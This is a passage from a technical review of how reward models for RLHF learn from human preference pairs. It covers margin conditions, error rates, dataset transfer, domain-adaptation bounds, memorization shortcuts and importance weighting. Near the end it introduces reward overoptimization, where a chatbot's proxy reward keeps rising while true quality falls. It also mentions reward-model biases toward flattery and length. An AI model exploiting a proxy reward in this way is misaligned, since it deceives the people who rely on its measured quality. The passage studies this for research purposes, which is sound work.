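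| Split in the population | 25 labels | 101 labels | 401 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–30 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 55–45 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 52.5–47.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

For any fixed preference split, the excess error eventually falls exponentially as labels are added. But the split with the largest excess error gets closer to even as labels accumulate, and the largest value in each column falls at the 1/√n rate, halving only when the number of labels quadruples. The excess error falls faster in a dataset without close pairs.

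Theorists state this as a condition on the distribution of u. The Massart condition requires every pair to have a lead of at least some h. The weaker Tsybakov condition allows close pairs but limits their number:

share of pairs with a lead of at most t ≤ C × t^κ, for every t.

This is no restriction when κ = 0. κ is 1 if leads are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and larger values of κ mean fewer close pairs. If a learner minimizes ranking errors over a simple class that contains the best ranking, its excess error shrinks as n^(−(1+κ)/(2+κ)), ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent is 1/2 at κ = 0, 2/3 at κ = 1 and close to 1 when κ is large. Under the Massart condition, the rate is V/(nh). For a linear head on 4,096 frozen features and 160,000 pairs, a minimum lead of h = 0.4 reduces the main term from 0.16 to 0.064.

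Clear preferences also help when converting log-loss to accuracy. Misranking a pair costs u in accuracy and, by Pinsker's inequality, at least u²/2 in log-loss. If every lead is at least h, then

accuracy ceiling − pairwise accuracy ≤ 2ε/h,

where ε is the excess log-loss. The square root in the general conversion is gone. With ε = 0.02 and h = 0.4, a model can be at most 10 points below the ceiling, compared with 20 in general. If leads are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the worst model misranks the closest pairs first, and the shortfall is at most (6ε)^(2/3)/2, or 12 points.

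### A margin condition for reward models

Luo and colleagues apply this idea to neural reward models. They measure success by regret, the true reward lost by always choosing the response with the highest learned reward. Their margin condition limits how often the best response to a prompt is only narrowly preferred. For each other response, the best one may win with a probability of 1/2 + t or less on no more than a fraction c × t^(α/(1−α)) of prompts. The parameter α ranges from 0, which imposes no restriction, to 1, where annotators never disagree about the best response. The exponent α/(1−α) corresponds to κ, so α = 0.5 gives κ = 1.

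Regret is provably at most a constant times the squared reward error raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α). For a network of suitable depth and width, the squared error shrinks as N^(−β/(d+2β)), where N is the number of preference pairs. Regret therefore shrinks as N^(−β/[(d+2β)(3−2α)]).

These exponents are lower than they need to be. The regret on a prompt is at most √2 times the reward error there, so even without a margin condition, regret grows no faster than the square root of the squared error, whereas the theorem has a cube root. With the condition, one can split losses at a threshold t. Losses below t occur only on prompts with a close contest, and losses above t require a large reward error. Choosing the best t gives a power of 1/(2 − α). The squared error can also shrink twice as fast as in the theorem, at the rate n^(−2β/(d+2β)) given above. The table shows both versions for 10 inputs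 and β = 2.

| Margin parameter α | Exponent in the theorem | Reduction from ten times the data | Exponent with both improvements | Reduction from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.048 | 10% | 0.143 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 15% | 0.190 | 35% |
| Near 1 | 0.143 | 28% | 0.286 | 48% |

The full theorem also contains a factor of (ln N)², which at first outweighs the slow decline, so with these values the squared-error bound rises with more data until N reaches about 1.2 million. For 4,096 inputs, the theorem's exponent is below 0.0005 even when α is near 1, so halving the regret would require multiplying the amount of data by a number with over 600 digits.

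High values of α are also hard to reconcile with a smooth reward. If prompts fill a connected space and the best response is A in one region and B in another, the difference between their rewards must be zero somewhere between the two regions. The share of prompts where this difference is within t of zero is then at least proportional to t, so α can't exceed 0.5. A higher value requires prompts that fall into separate groups, or one response that is best for all of them.

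A more basic difficulty for chatbots is that the condition compares the best response with every alternative, and the best answer to almost any prompt has a near-duplicate that differs by one word. Annotators would split about evenly between the two, however clear their preferences are on the pairs they actually see. Luo and colleagues say their condition can be verified from estimated winning probabilities. That may be true for a short list of candidate responses, but labels on random pairs provide little information about how the best response compares with each alternative.

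Their simulations avoid this problem by allowing only two responses per prompt. Each prompt is a list of 10 random numbers, and the true reward is a sine function of a weighted sum of the numbers' sines. They trained each network size 50 times on 16,384 comparisons, with widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13. Regret fell and then rose as the networks grew, but many intermediate sizes did about equally well. A developer therefore wouldn't need to know how smooth the reward is to choose a size.

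In a further experiment, they made between 10 and 80% of the training pairs ambiguous by redrawing the preference probability at random between 40 and 60%. Regret on clean test data rose and became more variable, as one would expect. This doesn't test the role of α, because making a share m of the pairs ambiguous shrinks the average lead on every prompt to 1 − m of its former size, which changes the constant c in the margin condition but not α. Making 80% of the pairs ambiguous does at least as much damage as cutting the training set from 16,384 pairs to about 650. These experiments don't test the predicted rate either, because they all used the same amount of data.

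### Are human preferences clear enough?

Human labels show no obvious gap between clear pairs and close ones. In Meta's Llama 2 data, accuracy falls steadily as preferences weaken, which is evidence against a large minimum lead. This doesn't determine κ, however, because accuracy also reflects the reward model's mistakes.

Several labels per pair are more informative. In *TASTE*, designers cast five votes on each pair of pictures. These votes can be compared with two simple assumptions that both match the designers' rate of agreement. One is that every pair has the same split, about 70–30. The other is that the splits vary between pairs, following a bell-shaped beta distribution centred on 50–50.

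| | Unanimous | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 17.3% | 36.1% | 46.6% |
| Same split on every pair | 16.5% | 38.6% | 44.9% |
| Beta distribution | 17.4% | 35.8% | 46.8% |

The beta distribution fits much better. It puts about 18% of pairs at a lead below 0.1, and the share with a lead below t is proportional to t when t is small, so κ is 1. But a mixture in which two thirds of the pairs split 60–40 and one third split 81–19 fits just as well, and it satisfies the Massart condition with h = 0.2. Five votes per pair determine only the averages of u² and u⁴, while the learning rate depends on how many leads are close to zero. Estimating the lead on a single pair to within 0.1 takes about 100 votes, and preference datasets rarely have more than a few per pair.

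Ratings of preference strength are cheaper to collect, but converting them into probabilities requires a further assumption. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a common scheme that assigns four grades of preference probabilities of 95, 85, 75 and 65%. This gives every pair a lead of at least 0.3, even pairs the annotator judged negligibly different. Meta's models ranked about 55% of those pairs correctly, which suggests a much smaller lead, though a better model might have ranked more of them correctly.

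Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, had GPT-4 grade the strength of preference on part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4's grades were well spread over the four levels, while a trained reward model's score differences clustered around zero. From this they conclude that the reward model doesn't distinguish enough between responses. The comparison is suggestive at best, because a grade from a single judge measures how strongly that judge prefers a response, while a Bradley–Terry score difference represents how many people would agree with the preference.

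### Dropping ambiguous pairs

If close pairs slow learning, a developer might remove them, and Luo and colleagues suggest that this may be necessary in practice. A guarantee for a model trained on the remaining pairs then applies only to new pairs that would pass the same filter. Suppose half of all pairs split 90–10 and half 55–45. The accuracy ceiling is 72.5% on all pairs and 90% on the clear ones. A model trained only on clear pairs might have a guarantee of 88% on those pairs. It has no guarantee on the close pairs, where its accuracy could be anywhere from 45 to 55%, so its overall accuracy would be between 66.5 and 71.5%. The possible loss is limited because mistakes on close pairs lower accuracy only slightly.

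Filtering by agreement also changes the rewards. Suppose a developer collects three labels per pair and keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. Among pairs on which people split 70–30, the filter keeps 37%, and 93% of those carry the majority's choice. For any split, the filter cubes the odds of the majority's choice, which triples every Bradley–Terry reward difference. Tripling the KL penalty in the chatbot's training would offset this.

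The filter also shrinks the training set. If annotators split 70–30 on every pair, 160,000 labels at three per pair leave fewer than 20,000 pairs after filtering, about an eighth as many as with one label per pair. At a gain of one point per doubling, this lowers accuracy by about 3 points, which the cleaner labels would have to make up. The discarded pairs are also the most informative about small reward differences.

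An alternative is to keep all pairs and use the strength ratings. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score difference inside the loss, so that the model had to score the responses further apart when the annotator saw a larger difference between them. When Qin and colleagues used GPT-4's grades as margins, accuracy on the HH-RLHF test set rose from 60.8% to 61.7%. Afsharrad and colleagues instead divided the range of score differences into seven intervals, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and trained the boundaries between them together with the rewards.

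The paper compares the main version of its method with three simpler ways of using the ratings, on two datasets and three base models. The main version had the highest average accuracy on RewardBench in three of the six cases, by as much as 4 points, and trailed the best simpler method by as much as 4 points in the other three. On held-out pairs, it predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time. Ratings evidently carry some information that binary labels lack, but these results don't show that using them changes how quickly accuracy rises with more data.

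### Rates against measured curves

Suppose a reward model trained on 10,000 pairs is 10 points below the best accuracy it could reach with unlimited data. The table shows how many of those points would remain with more data under several rates. Bai and colleagues fitted the logarithmic law to Anthropic's helpfulness data. Under that law, accuracy rises by about 3.5 points with each tenfold increase in the number of pairs.

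| Rate | 10,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 1 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 10 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| n^(−1/2) | 10 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| n^(−0.19) | 10 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| Fitted logarithmic law | 10 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| n^(−0.048) | 10 | 9.0 | 8.0 |

On this assumption, the standard rate of n^(−1/2) predicts a gain of almost 7 points between 10,000 and 100,000 pairs, twice the measured gain. An exponent of 0.19 matches the logarithmic law over the first tenfold increase and differs from it by about a point after the second.

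But the exponent depends on the assumption of 10 points, which is arbitrary. For Anthropic's largest model, the fitted formula gives 68.4% accuracy at 10,000 pairs and 71.5% at 80,000. The next table shows which power law matches both values for different limiting accuracies.

| Accuracy with unlimited data | Exponent that fits the two points |
|---|---|
| 73% | 0.55 |
| 76% | 0.26 |
| 80% | 0.15 |
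| 85% | 0.10 |

If accuracy couldn't exceed about 73%, the textbook rate of n^(−1/2) would be right. Such a limit can't be ruled out, because Meta's helpfulness model reached 72% on the same kind of data after training on far more comparisons, and the limit for a given architecture may be lower than the accuracy ceiling. If the limit is 80% or more, learning is much slower than the textbook rate. A measured learning curve therefore can't confirm or refute a predicted rate until the curve visibly flattens.

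### A few important directions or many rare cases

If the slow rates are real, one explanation is that reward models learn a smooth function of a moderate number of inputs. Pretraining gives the network thousands of features, but preferences may depend on only a few combinations of them. With β = 2 and α = 0.5, the improved version of the bound by Luo and colleagues gives exponents of 0.25 to 0.10 for about 7 to 23 inputs. People could plausibly care about that many qualities in an answer, and it is far fewer than 4,096. However, this calculation doesn't measure the number of inputs, because the exponent depends on d and β only through their ratio, so a very smooth function of many inputs can give the same curve as a rougher function of a few.

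Another explanation is that preferences consist of many separate cases, most of them rare. For example, there might be a million kinds of pair, with the second most common half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. A model might guess on each kind until it has seen a certain number of examples, then rank 70% of such pairs correctly. Doubling the data would then double the number of kinds it has learned. Because the newly learned kinds are rarer than the old ones, each doubling would add about the same share of all pairs, roughly 5%. Accuracy on those pairs would rise from 50% to 70%, so overall accuracy would rise by about one point per doubling, as in the fitted law, until the model had learned every kind.

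The numbers in this example are chosen to fit, but the StackExchange experiment makes the idea more credible, because most of the later improvement there came from exceptions to the preference for longer answers. The slow improvement that Aouad and colleagues found with noise-free labels is compatible with both explanations.

If the rare-case explanation is right, a developer could speed up learning by searching for those cases instead of sampling more pairs at random. If the cause is instead a smooth function of 20 inputs, there may be no particular set of pairs worth searching for.

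### Many values and the arrangement of comparisons

A theorem about learning many separate things at once comes from work on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The change in the chatbot's probability of writing a response, relative to the starting model, acts as the reward. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, follow the reward difference on each example through a limited number of training steps, as in real fine-tuning. In the published version, *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2025), they bound the error for a dataset that covers K different values with Q examples of each:

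error on new examples ≤ 2KQ² × e^(−Q/45).

For ten values, the bound is 50% at 763 examples per value and 5% at 880. For a thousand values, a bound of 5% requires about 1,110 examples per value. The number needed per value grows only with the logarithm of K, the number of values, so the total grows slightly faster than K.

The exponential decline is much faster than any measured curve on human labels. It depends on strong assumptions. Each value has its own direction in the network's features, perpendicular to the others, and the responses in the main theorem are single words. Examples of the same value consistently point the same way, so this setting is close to the extreme case of clear preferences. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* extends the approach to wrong and uncertain labels and describes how the guarantee weakens as such labels become more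 common.

The theorem is consistent with slow gains from more data if some values appear less often than others. Each value needs its own examples, so a dataset would need almost 9 million pairs to include 880 examples of a value that appears in one pair out of 10,000. Im and Li warn that a larger dataset won't solve the problem if it neglects some groups' values.

The researchers tested the setup with short statements that express a personality trait or opinion, such as a dislike of risk. The model had to answer whether it would say the statement. In Llama-3.1-8B, the features of different traits had a large common component, and after subtracting it, the remainders were nearly perpendicular, as the theorem assumes. The researchers then trained on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 traits. Reward differences grew more slowly with more traits, and a straight line in K explained 95 to 99% of the variation in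 test error for three base models. This agrees with the factor of K in the bound. The experiments did not test the exponential dependence on Q, because they varied the number of traits and not the number of examples per trait.

The rate may also depend on which responses annotators compare. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) represents the possible responses to a prompt as points in a network. Comparisons link some points, and pretraining links others, because a pretrained model already treats similar responses alike. The reward difference between two responses is estimated along a path between them, and each link adds uncertainty.

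How fast the average uncertainty falls with more comparisons depends on how the responses cluster. Suppose the responses are split into M groups of similar size, and the average uncertainty within a group is measured using only the links from pretraining. If this within-group uncertainty falls as a power of M, uncertainty about rewards also falls as a power of n, up to logarithmic factors. If it falls only with the logarithm of M, uncertainty about rewards falls only as a power of log n. With an exponent of 1, going from 10,000 to 100,000 pairs would then reduce uncertainty by 20%. The theory therefore allows both power laws and almost flat curves. Predicting which one a real task follows requires measuring the clustering, which Qiu and colleagues leave to future work.

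They use it to propose a practical method, generating responses as a tree in which several responses share the same opening and branch at later points. Annotators then compare two branches. According to their theorem, this reduces uncertainty faster than comparing independently written responses when the task is diverse and the links from pretraining are weak. When those links are very strong, independent responses do better, and in the remaining cases the two methods are equally good.

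To test the proposal, they trained reward models on about 20,000 pairs of each type, labelled by GPT-4, and used them to train chatbots. GPT-4 preferred the chatbot from the tree-based reward model in 74% of comparisons on general conversation, 63% on mathematics problems and 58% on dialogue summaries. The advantage is considerable for a change that needs no additional labels. But it may have a simpler cause than the one the theory proposes. Two responses with the same opening differ in fewer ways, so the judge has less to read and the label shows more precisely what made one response better. An experiment that varied the number of pairs could help distinguish these explanations, because the theory predicts that the advantage changes with n.

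## Transfer between preference datasets and domain-adaptation bounds

The learning rates in the previous section apply to new pairs from the same source as the training pairs. Reward models are usually less accurate on pairs from other datasets. Small reward models trained on one of three popular preference datasets and tested on another were on average 10 percentage points less accurate than models trained on the test dataset's own pairs. The standard bound for this situation guarantees nothing if the two datasets are easy to tell apart. More recent bounds contain factors that are either very large or impossible to observe in advance.

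### The standard bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, call the training data the source and the data on which the model will be used the target. Apart from a term for sampling error, they prove that for every model h in a class,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + d/2 + λ.

The divergence d measures how much source and target pairs differ. It is twice the largest difference, over all choices of two reward models in the class, between how often the two models disagree on source pairs and how often they disagree on target pairs. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model in the class can reach.

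The proof uses the model h* that reaches this lowest sum. If h ranks a target pair wrongly, then either h* also ranks it wrongly or the two models disagree on it. Their disagreement rate is at most d/2 higher on target pairs than on source pairs. On source pairs, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

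If two groups of annotators want different things, λ is large. Suppose both groups label the same pairs, but one always prefers the shorter response and the other always prefers the longer one. The divergence is zero because the pairs are identical. But whenever a model is right about a pair for one group, it is wrong for the other, so λ is 1. If the groups differ on only 20% of pairs and are otherwise consistent, λ is at least 0.2.

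Label noise also increases λ, once for each dataset. If no model can exceed 76% accuracy on either dataset, λ is at least 0.48 and the source error at least 0.24. The bound on target error is then at least 0.72, which is worse than guessing, even if source and target are the same dataset. The bound can beat guessing only if the accuracy ceiling is above 83% on both. The estimated ceiling for OpenAI's Reddit summaries was 80 to 83%, so the bound is vacuous there even without any shift.

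Stopping the proof one step earlier avoids most of this problem. The target error of h is at most the target error of h*, plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on source pairs, plus d/2. If h* has a target error of 24% and the two models disagree on 10% of source pairs, the bound is 34% plus d/2. That leaves 16 points for the divergence. (Nobody knows h*, so a developer couldn't calculate this version.)

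### When a classifier can tell the datasets apart

A developer can estimate the divergence without any preference labels by mixing pairs from both datasets and training a classifier to recognize where each pair came from. In an earlier paper, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, give the formula

d ≈ 2 × (1 − 2 × classifier's error rate).

If the classifier is right 95% of the time, d is about 1.8 and d/2 is about 0.9. With a source error of 30%, the bound on the target error is 120% before adding λ. Even the more generous version of the bound, which leaves 16 points for d/2, would require the classifier to be right no more than 58% of the time. A classifier would probably do far better, because preference datasets differ in topic, length, formatting and the chatbots that wrote the responses.

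The bound is so high because it covers models that training is unlikely to produce. A large network that can tell which dataset a pair comes from can presumably represent two reward models that agree on every source pair and give opposite rankings on every target pair. Their source errors are equal, so no amount of source data would show which is better on the target.

The true value could be higher than the estimated 0.9 because, as Ben-David and colleagues point out, a better classifier might separate the datasets more reliably. The theorem's sampling term is also large. It is 3.2 for a linear head on 4,096 frozen features with 160,000 unlabelled pairs from each dataset, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 260 million pairs from each.

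In the earlier paper, a part-of-speech tagger trained on financial news transferred well to biomedical abstracts even though the divergence d was about 1.8, near its maximum of 2. It mislabeled 25.3% of words. Describing each word by features that behave similarly in both kinds of text lowered d to 0.21 and the error to 21.6%. Random combinations of the original features lowered d about as much, but the error rose to 56.1% because they had lost information needed for the task.

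### Accuracy on other datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained reward models on three datasets and tested each model on all three. The table shows pairwise accuracy for a network with 2 billion parameters.

| Training data | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 58.0% | 74.4% |
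| HH-RLHF | 63.9% | 70.4% | 67.4% |
| Arena votes | 66.2% | 54.2% | 74.1% |

Comparisons within a column are more informative than comparisons within a row, because all the models in a column are tested on data with the same label noise. Training on a different dataset lowered accuracy by 12 to 14 points on UltraFeedback, 12 to 16 points on HH-RLHF, and either 7 points or none on the Arena votes. The UltraFeedback model matched the Arena-trained model on Arena votes, even though its training labels came from GPT-4. It had far more training data, which may have compensated for the mismatch.

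These losses are much smaller than the 90 points that the divergence term allows, but large compared with the 15 to 25 points by which reward models typically beat guessing. On HH-RLHF data, the model trained on Arena votes beat guessing by only 4 points, compared with 20 points for a model trained on HH-RLHF.

On the safety pairs in RewardBench, the same three models scored 52.4%, 74.1% and 37.7%. The last figure, for the model trained on Arena votes, is well below chance. Unfamiliar prompts alone would push accuracy towards 50%, so this model must have learned something that the test labels contradict, plausibly because Arena users tend to vote for answers over refusals, while the refusal is the preferred response in many safety pairs.

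### Forum votes and the mathematics model

Wang and colleagues compared sources more evenly, using 800,000 pairs from each forum and the same 7-billion-parameter network. They also trained a model only on StackExchange's mathematics board.

| Training data | Arena votes | Checkable answers | Benchmark labelled mainly by GPT-4 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 69.0% |
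| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 59.5% | 77.0% |
| StackExchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 76.7% | 84.4% |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 75.0% | 83.3% |

Restricting the training data to mathematics hardly changed the results. A classifier could easily distinguish mathematics questions from ordinary chatbot requests, so the divergence term must be close to its maximum. Reddit covers a much wider range of topics, but the Reddit model was almost 8 points less accurate on Arena votes. Voters' tastes seem to matter more here than the topics of the questions. The forums may also differ in how noisy their votes are, which would affect transfer even if their voters had the same tastes.

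The researchers also trained a separate model on each of the three forums and on HelpSteer2, and tested each model on the other sources. Of the forum models, the one trained on StackExchange transferred best.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

Lin and colleagues mainly wanted to compare ordinary, explicit reward models with the implicit reward models in chatbots trained with DPO. In three of their five settings, the test pairs came from different datasets. In the fourth, only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and the same annotators judged the summaries. In the fifth, the prompts stayed the same but newer chatbots wrote the responses.

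On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model won 52% of its comparisons with the implicit model. On shifted data, it won more than 90%, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3 points lower on average and 7 points lower in the worst case. The difference carried over to chatbot training. After two further rounds of DPO on new prompts, a chatbot trained on pairs ranked by the explicit model beat GPT-4's answers 13.9% of the time, compared with 11.1% for one trained on pairs ranked by the implicit model.

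Razin et al. (2026), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute the weakness of implicit reward models to a heavier reliance on superficial cues in the exact wording of responses. They found evidence against the explanation that these models struggle when writing a good answer is harder than recognizing one.

The standard bound is little help in choosing between the two, because their source errors are about equal and the classifier that tells the datasets apart gives the same divergence estimate for both.

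### Preferences written into the prompt

RMGAP, the benchmark in which language models rewrite a request to suit each of four responses, tests a different kind of transfer. Zhou and Li varied the responses in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structural coherence, each on a five-level scale. Any two responses to a request differ by at least eight steps, summed across the scales.

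A reward model that ignored the prompt would get exactly half of these comparisons right. Each pair of responses is compared under both prompts, and each response should win under its own. A model that gives each response one fixed score prefers the same response both times, so it is right once. The best model's 70% accuracy means that it gets both comparisons right for at least 40% of response pairs. For the rest, it may prefer one style whatever the prompt requests.

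That model ranked 73% of pairs correctly in both chat and safety, 68% in writing and 66% in reasoning. The reasoning answers had all passed a correctness check, so only style distinguished them. Zhou and Li suggest that derivations and code leave less room for visible differences in style.

They also paraphrased each prompt twice and checked whether the ranking of all four responses stayed the same. The best ordinary reward model kept the same ranking in 58% of cases. A language model with 235 billion parameters, asked to rank all four responses at once, was almost as accurate on pairs but consistent in only 16% of cases. High consistency doesn't imply accuracy, since a model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent. Two chatbots trained with DPO were consistent in 56% and 59% of cases but ranked only about 55% of pairs correctly.

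### Shortcuts that work on one dataset

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for features of a dataset that a reward model learns but that are weak evidence of human preferences in general. They used two collections of human comparisons, PRISM and Community, and trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model 25 times on different subsets of each. Each pair was in the training data for 20 of the 25 models and was held out for the other 5, with all of one person's pairs either included or held out together. For each pair, the researchers compared the average probability assigned to the preferred response by models trained on the pair with the average from models that were not. A large difference means the models had to memorize the pair.

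In PRISM, which contains responses from 21 chatbots, the chatbot that wrote each response was one of the strongest predictors of how the reward models behaved. The models had learned to favour some chatbots' styles and had to memorize the pairs in which a person preferred a response from a less popular chatbot. In Community, the models did worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. These people did not differ from the others in their English or the topics they discussed, but almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

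The reward models also relied on length and on whether a response complied with the request. They applied these rules readily to unseen pairs and memorized exceptions, such as a one-word preferred answer. The StackExchange runs showed a similar pattern.

Verhoeven and colleagues also report that memorization was strongest where people had expressed a clear preference, and consider this a waste of the model's capacity. The training objective for PRISM included the strength of each preference, which may have caused part of this effect. But the pattern also appeared in Community, where the models had no direct access to that information.

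A shortcut can inflate a reward model's accuracy. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset compare two chatbots, and the model ranks 75% of them correctly by favoring one chatbot's style. If it ranks 60% of the other pairs correctly, its overall accuracy is 67.5%. On a dataset where both responses always come from the same chatbot, its accuracy would fall to 60%. Held-out pairs from the original source can't reveal this, because the shortcut works on them too.

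The researchers did not test their models on other datasets, so they are inferring that these shortcuts will cause failures elsewhere. Their estimates for held-out pairs are also noisy because they used only five models for each pair. But the problem isn't confined to small models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found a bias towards particular chatbots' styles, along with the familiar biases towards length, flattery and overconfidence.

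### Reweighting the training pairs

If the source and target differ only in how often each kind of pair occurs, a developer can correct for it by weighting the training pairs. A pair that is three times as common in the target as in the source counts three times. Ackermann and colleagues use this method, called importance weighting, to keep a reward model accurate as RLHF changes the chatbot's responses. For a prompt x with responses A and B, the weight is

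w = [π_new(A|x) × π_new(B|x)] / [π_old(A|x) × π_old(B|x)],

where π_old and π_new are the probabilities that the original and current chatbots write each response. The full ratio also contains the probability of the prompt and the chance that an annotator prefers A to B. Both cancel, because the method assumes that the prompts and the annotators stay the same.

The theorem multiplies the usual bound on estimation error by the largest possible weight, W. For the linear head on frozen features, that bound was 0.067, compared with 0.082 for guessing, so the guarantee is no better than guessing once W exceeds about 1.2. Real weights can be far larger. If the new chatbot gives each word in two 200-word responses a probability 5% higher than before, the weight for that pair is 1.05⁴⁰⁰, or about 300 million.

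Weights of this size would let a few pairs dominate training, so in the language-model experiments the researchers raised the ratio to the power 0.001, among other adjustments. This exponent reduces a weight of 300 million to 1.02. The experiments therefore tested a much milder correction than the one in the theorem.

The method still worked well, raising the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter summarization chatbot against reference summaries from 63% to 74%, according to a separate reward model. But it also changes the KL penalty to keep the chatbot close to its most recent version instead of the original. In a single-run comparison, ordinary training reached 59.6%, changing the penalty but keeping the old reward model reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so most of the gain came from the penalty. Exponents up to 30 times larger, which make the weights less uniform, showed no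 clear trend.

Importance weighting would be harder to apply between two public datasets. Ackermann and colleagues note that it requires the probability of every training response under the chatbot that wrote it. The developer of a new reward model often doesn't have that chatbot, and nobody knows the probability of each prompt.

### A separate term for reward shift

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the difference between a trained chatbot's measured performance and its performance under the true reward. Two of the three terms come from testing on a finite sample and from cutting off extreme values in the KL penalty. The third is for reward shift:

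error in average reward ≤ C × (root-mean-square reward error on the training distribution).

The squared coverage coefficient, C², is the average over the training distribution of the squared ratio of the new chatbot's probabilities to the training distribution's. The bound follows from writing the new chatbot's average reward error as a weighted average over the training distribution and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

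If the new chatbot produces only responses that made up 1% of the old distribution, C is 10. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the bound is then 1, the whole range of the rewards. C also grows exponentially with response length. If the average squared ratio is 1.02 for each word, independently of the other words, C is about 7 for a 200-word response and about 20,000 for a 1,000-word response.

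Tang and colleagues split C into a factor for prompts and a factor for responses, which helps locate the source of a shift. But neither C nor the reward error is easy to estimate before deployment. A developer who has both the old and new chatbots can estimate C² for the change in responses by sampling the new chatbot's responses to the training prompts and averaging the ratio of new to old probability. Rare responses can dominate this average. For example, a response that the new chatbot writes once in 10,000 times, and that is a million times more likely than before, adds 100 to C², but a sample of 1,000 responses would probably miss it. The prompt factor requires an estimate of how likely each prompt is in both settings.

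The reward error is even harder to measure, and the paper describes it as "typically not directly observable" from preference labels. A developer could try to derive it from excess log-loss, but would need to know the lowest attainable log-loss, which requires repeated labels on the same pairs. By the conversion in an earlier section, an excess of 0.02 allows an error of 0.45 in reward differences that never exceed 1. Even if the same figure held for the rewards themselves, the bound would be vacuous once C exceeded 2.2. Comparisons also don't determine the constant added to every reward for a given prompt, and an error in that constant counts as reward error in this bound.

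The formula supports the practical advice to collect comparisons of responses close to those the final chatbot will write, because this lowers C even if nobody can calculate it.

### New prompts and new people

Importance weighting and the bound by Tang and colleagues both assume that the same preferences apply before and after the shift. The annotators' preferences cancel out of the importance weights, and the bound uses one fixed target reward. Both methods therefore cover changes in the prompts or responses but not a change in whose preferences count. They don't cover the small drop in accuracy that Ouyang and colleagues measured on new annotators, or any conflict between Arena voters and the creators of a safety benchmark.

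The bound by Ben-David and colleagues accounts for a change of annotators through λ, the lowest combined error that any single model in the class can achieve on both datasets, but λ can't be estimated from unlabelled data. If two groups label the same pairs differently, a classifier that sees only the pairs can't tell the datasets apart, so the estimated divergence is zero however much the groups disagree.

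Having some labels from the new group makes a guarantee possible. Ben-David and colleagues also analyse training on a mixture, with weight α on the target error and 1 − α on the source error. The mixed error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α) × (d/2 + λ). If the groups differ on 20% of otherwise noise-free pairs and α is 0.5, the two errors differ by at most 10 percentage points. A developer can also use the new labels to test the reward model. With 1,000 independent pairs from the new group, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in its measured accuracy for that group to 4.3 points at 95% confidence, regardless of the divergence and λ.

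The prompt can also state who is asking or what they want, as in RMGAP. One model can then fit both groups' preferences, and λ falls to the level set by label noise. But a classifier can identify each prompt's group from that added text, so d/2 rises to 1 and the bound is as uninformative as before.

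## Measured gaps between proxy reward and gold reward

When developers optimize a chatbot against a reward model, the true quality of its answers tends to rise at first and fall later, while the reward model's score keeps rising. The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs only loosely predicts how much quality the chatbot gains. The correlation between the two was 0.77 in a study with human voters and 0.6 to 0.75 in one with simulated voters. In some experiments, the less accurate reward model produced the better chatbot.

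### A large model in place of annotators

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human labels. To avoid this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the annotators with a fixed reward model and treated its score, the gold reward, as true quality. They used this gold model to label pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy models on the labels, and optimized a chatbot against each proxy. Since the gold model can score any response, they could compare proxy and gold reward at every stage.

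The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers held back 10% of them for testing. The response with the higher gold reward was always labelled as the better one, so the labels contained no noise and the highest possible accuracy was 100%.

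"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" optimized a chatbot with 1.2 billion parameters using best-of-N, with N up to 60,000, and reinforcement learning with the PPO algorithm, without a KL penalty in most runs. For both methods, it tracked the KL divergence from the starting chatbot. For best-of-N, this divergence equals ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 nats for N = 10 and 10 nats for N = 60,000.

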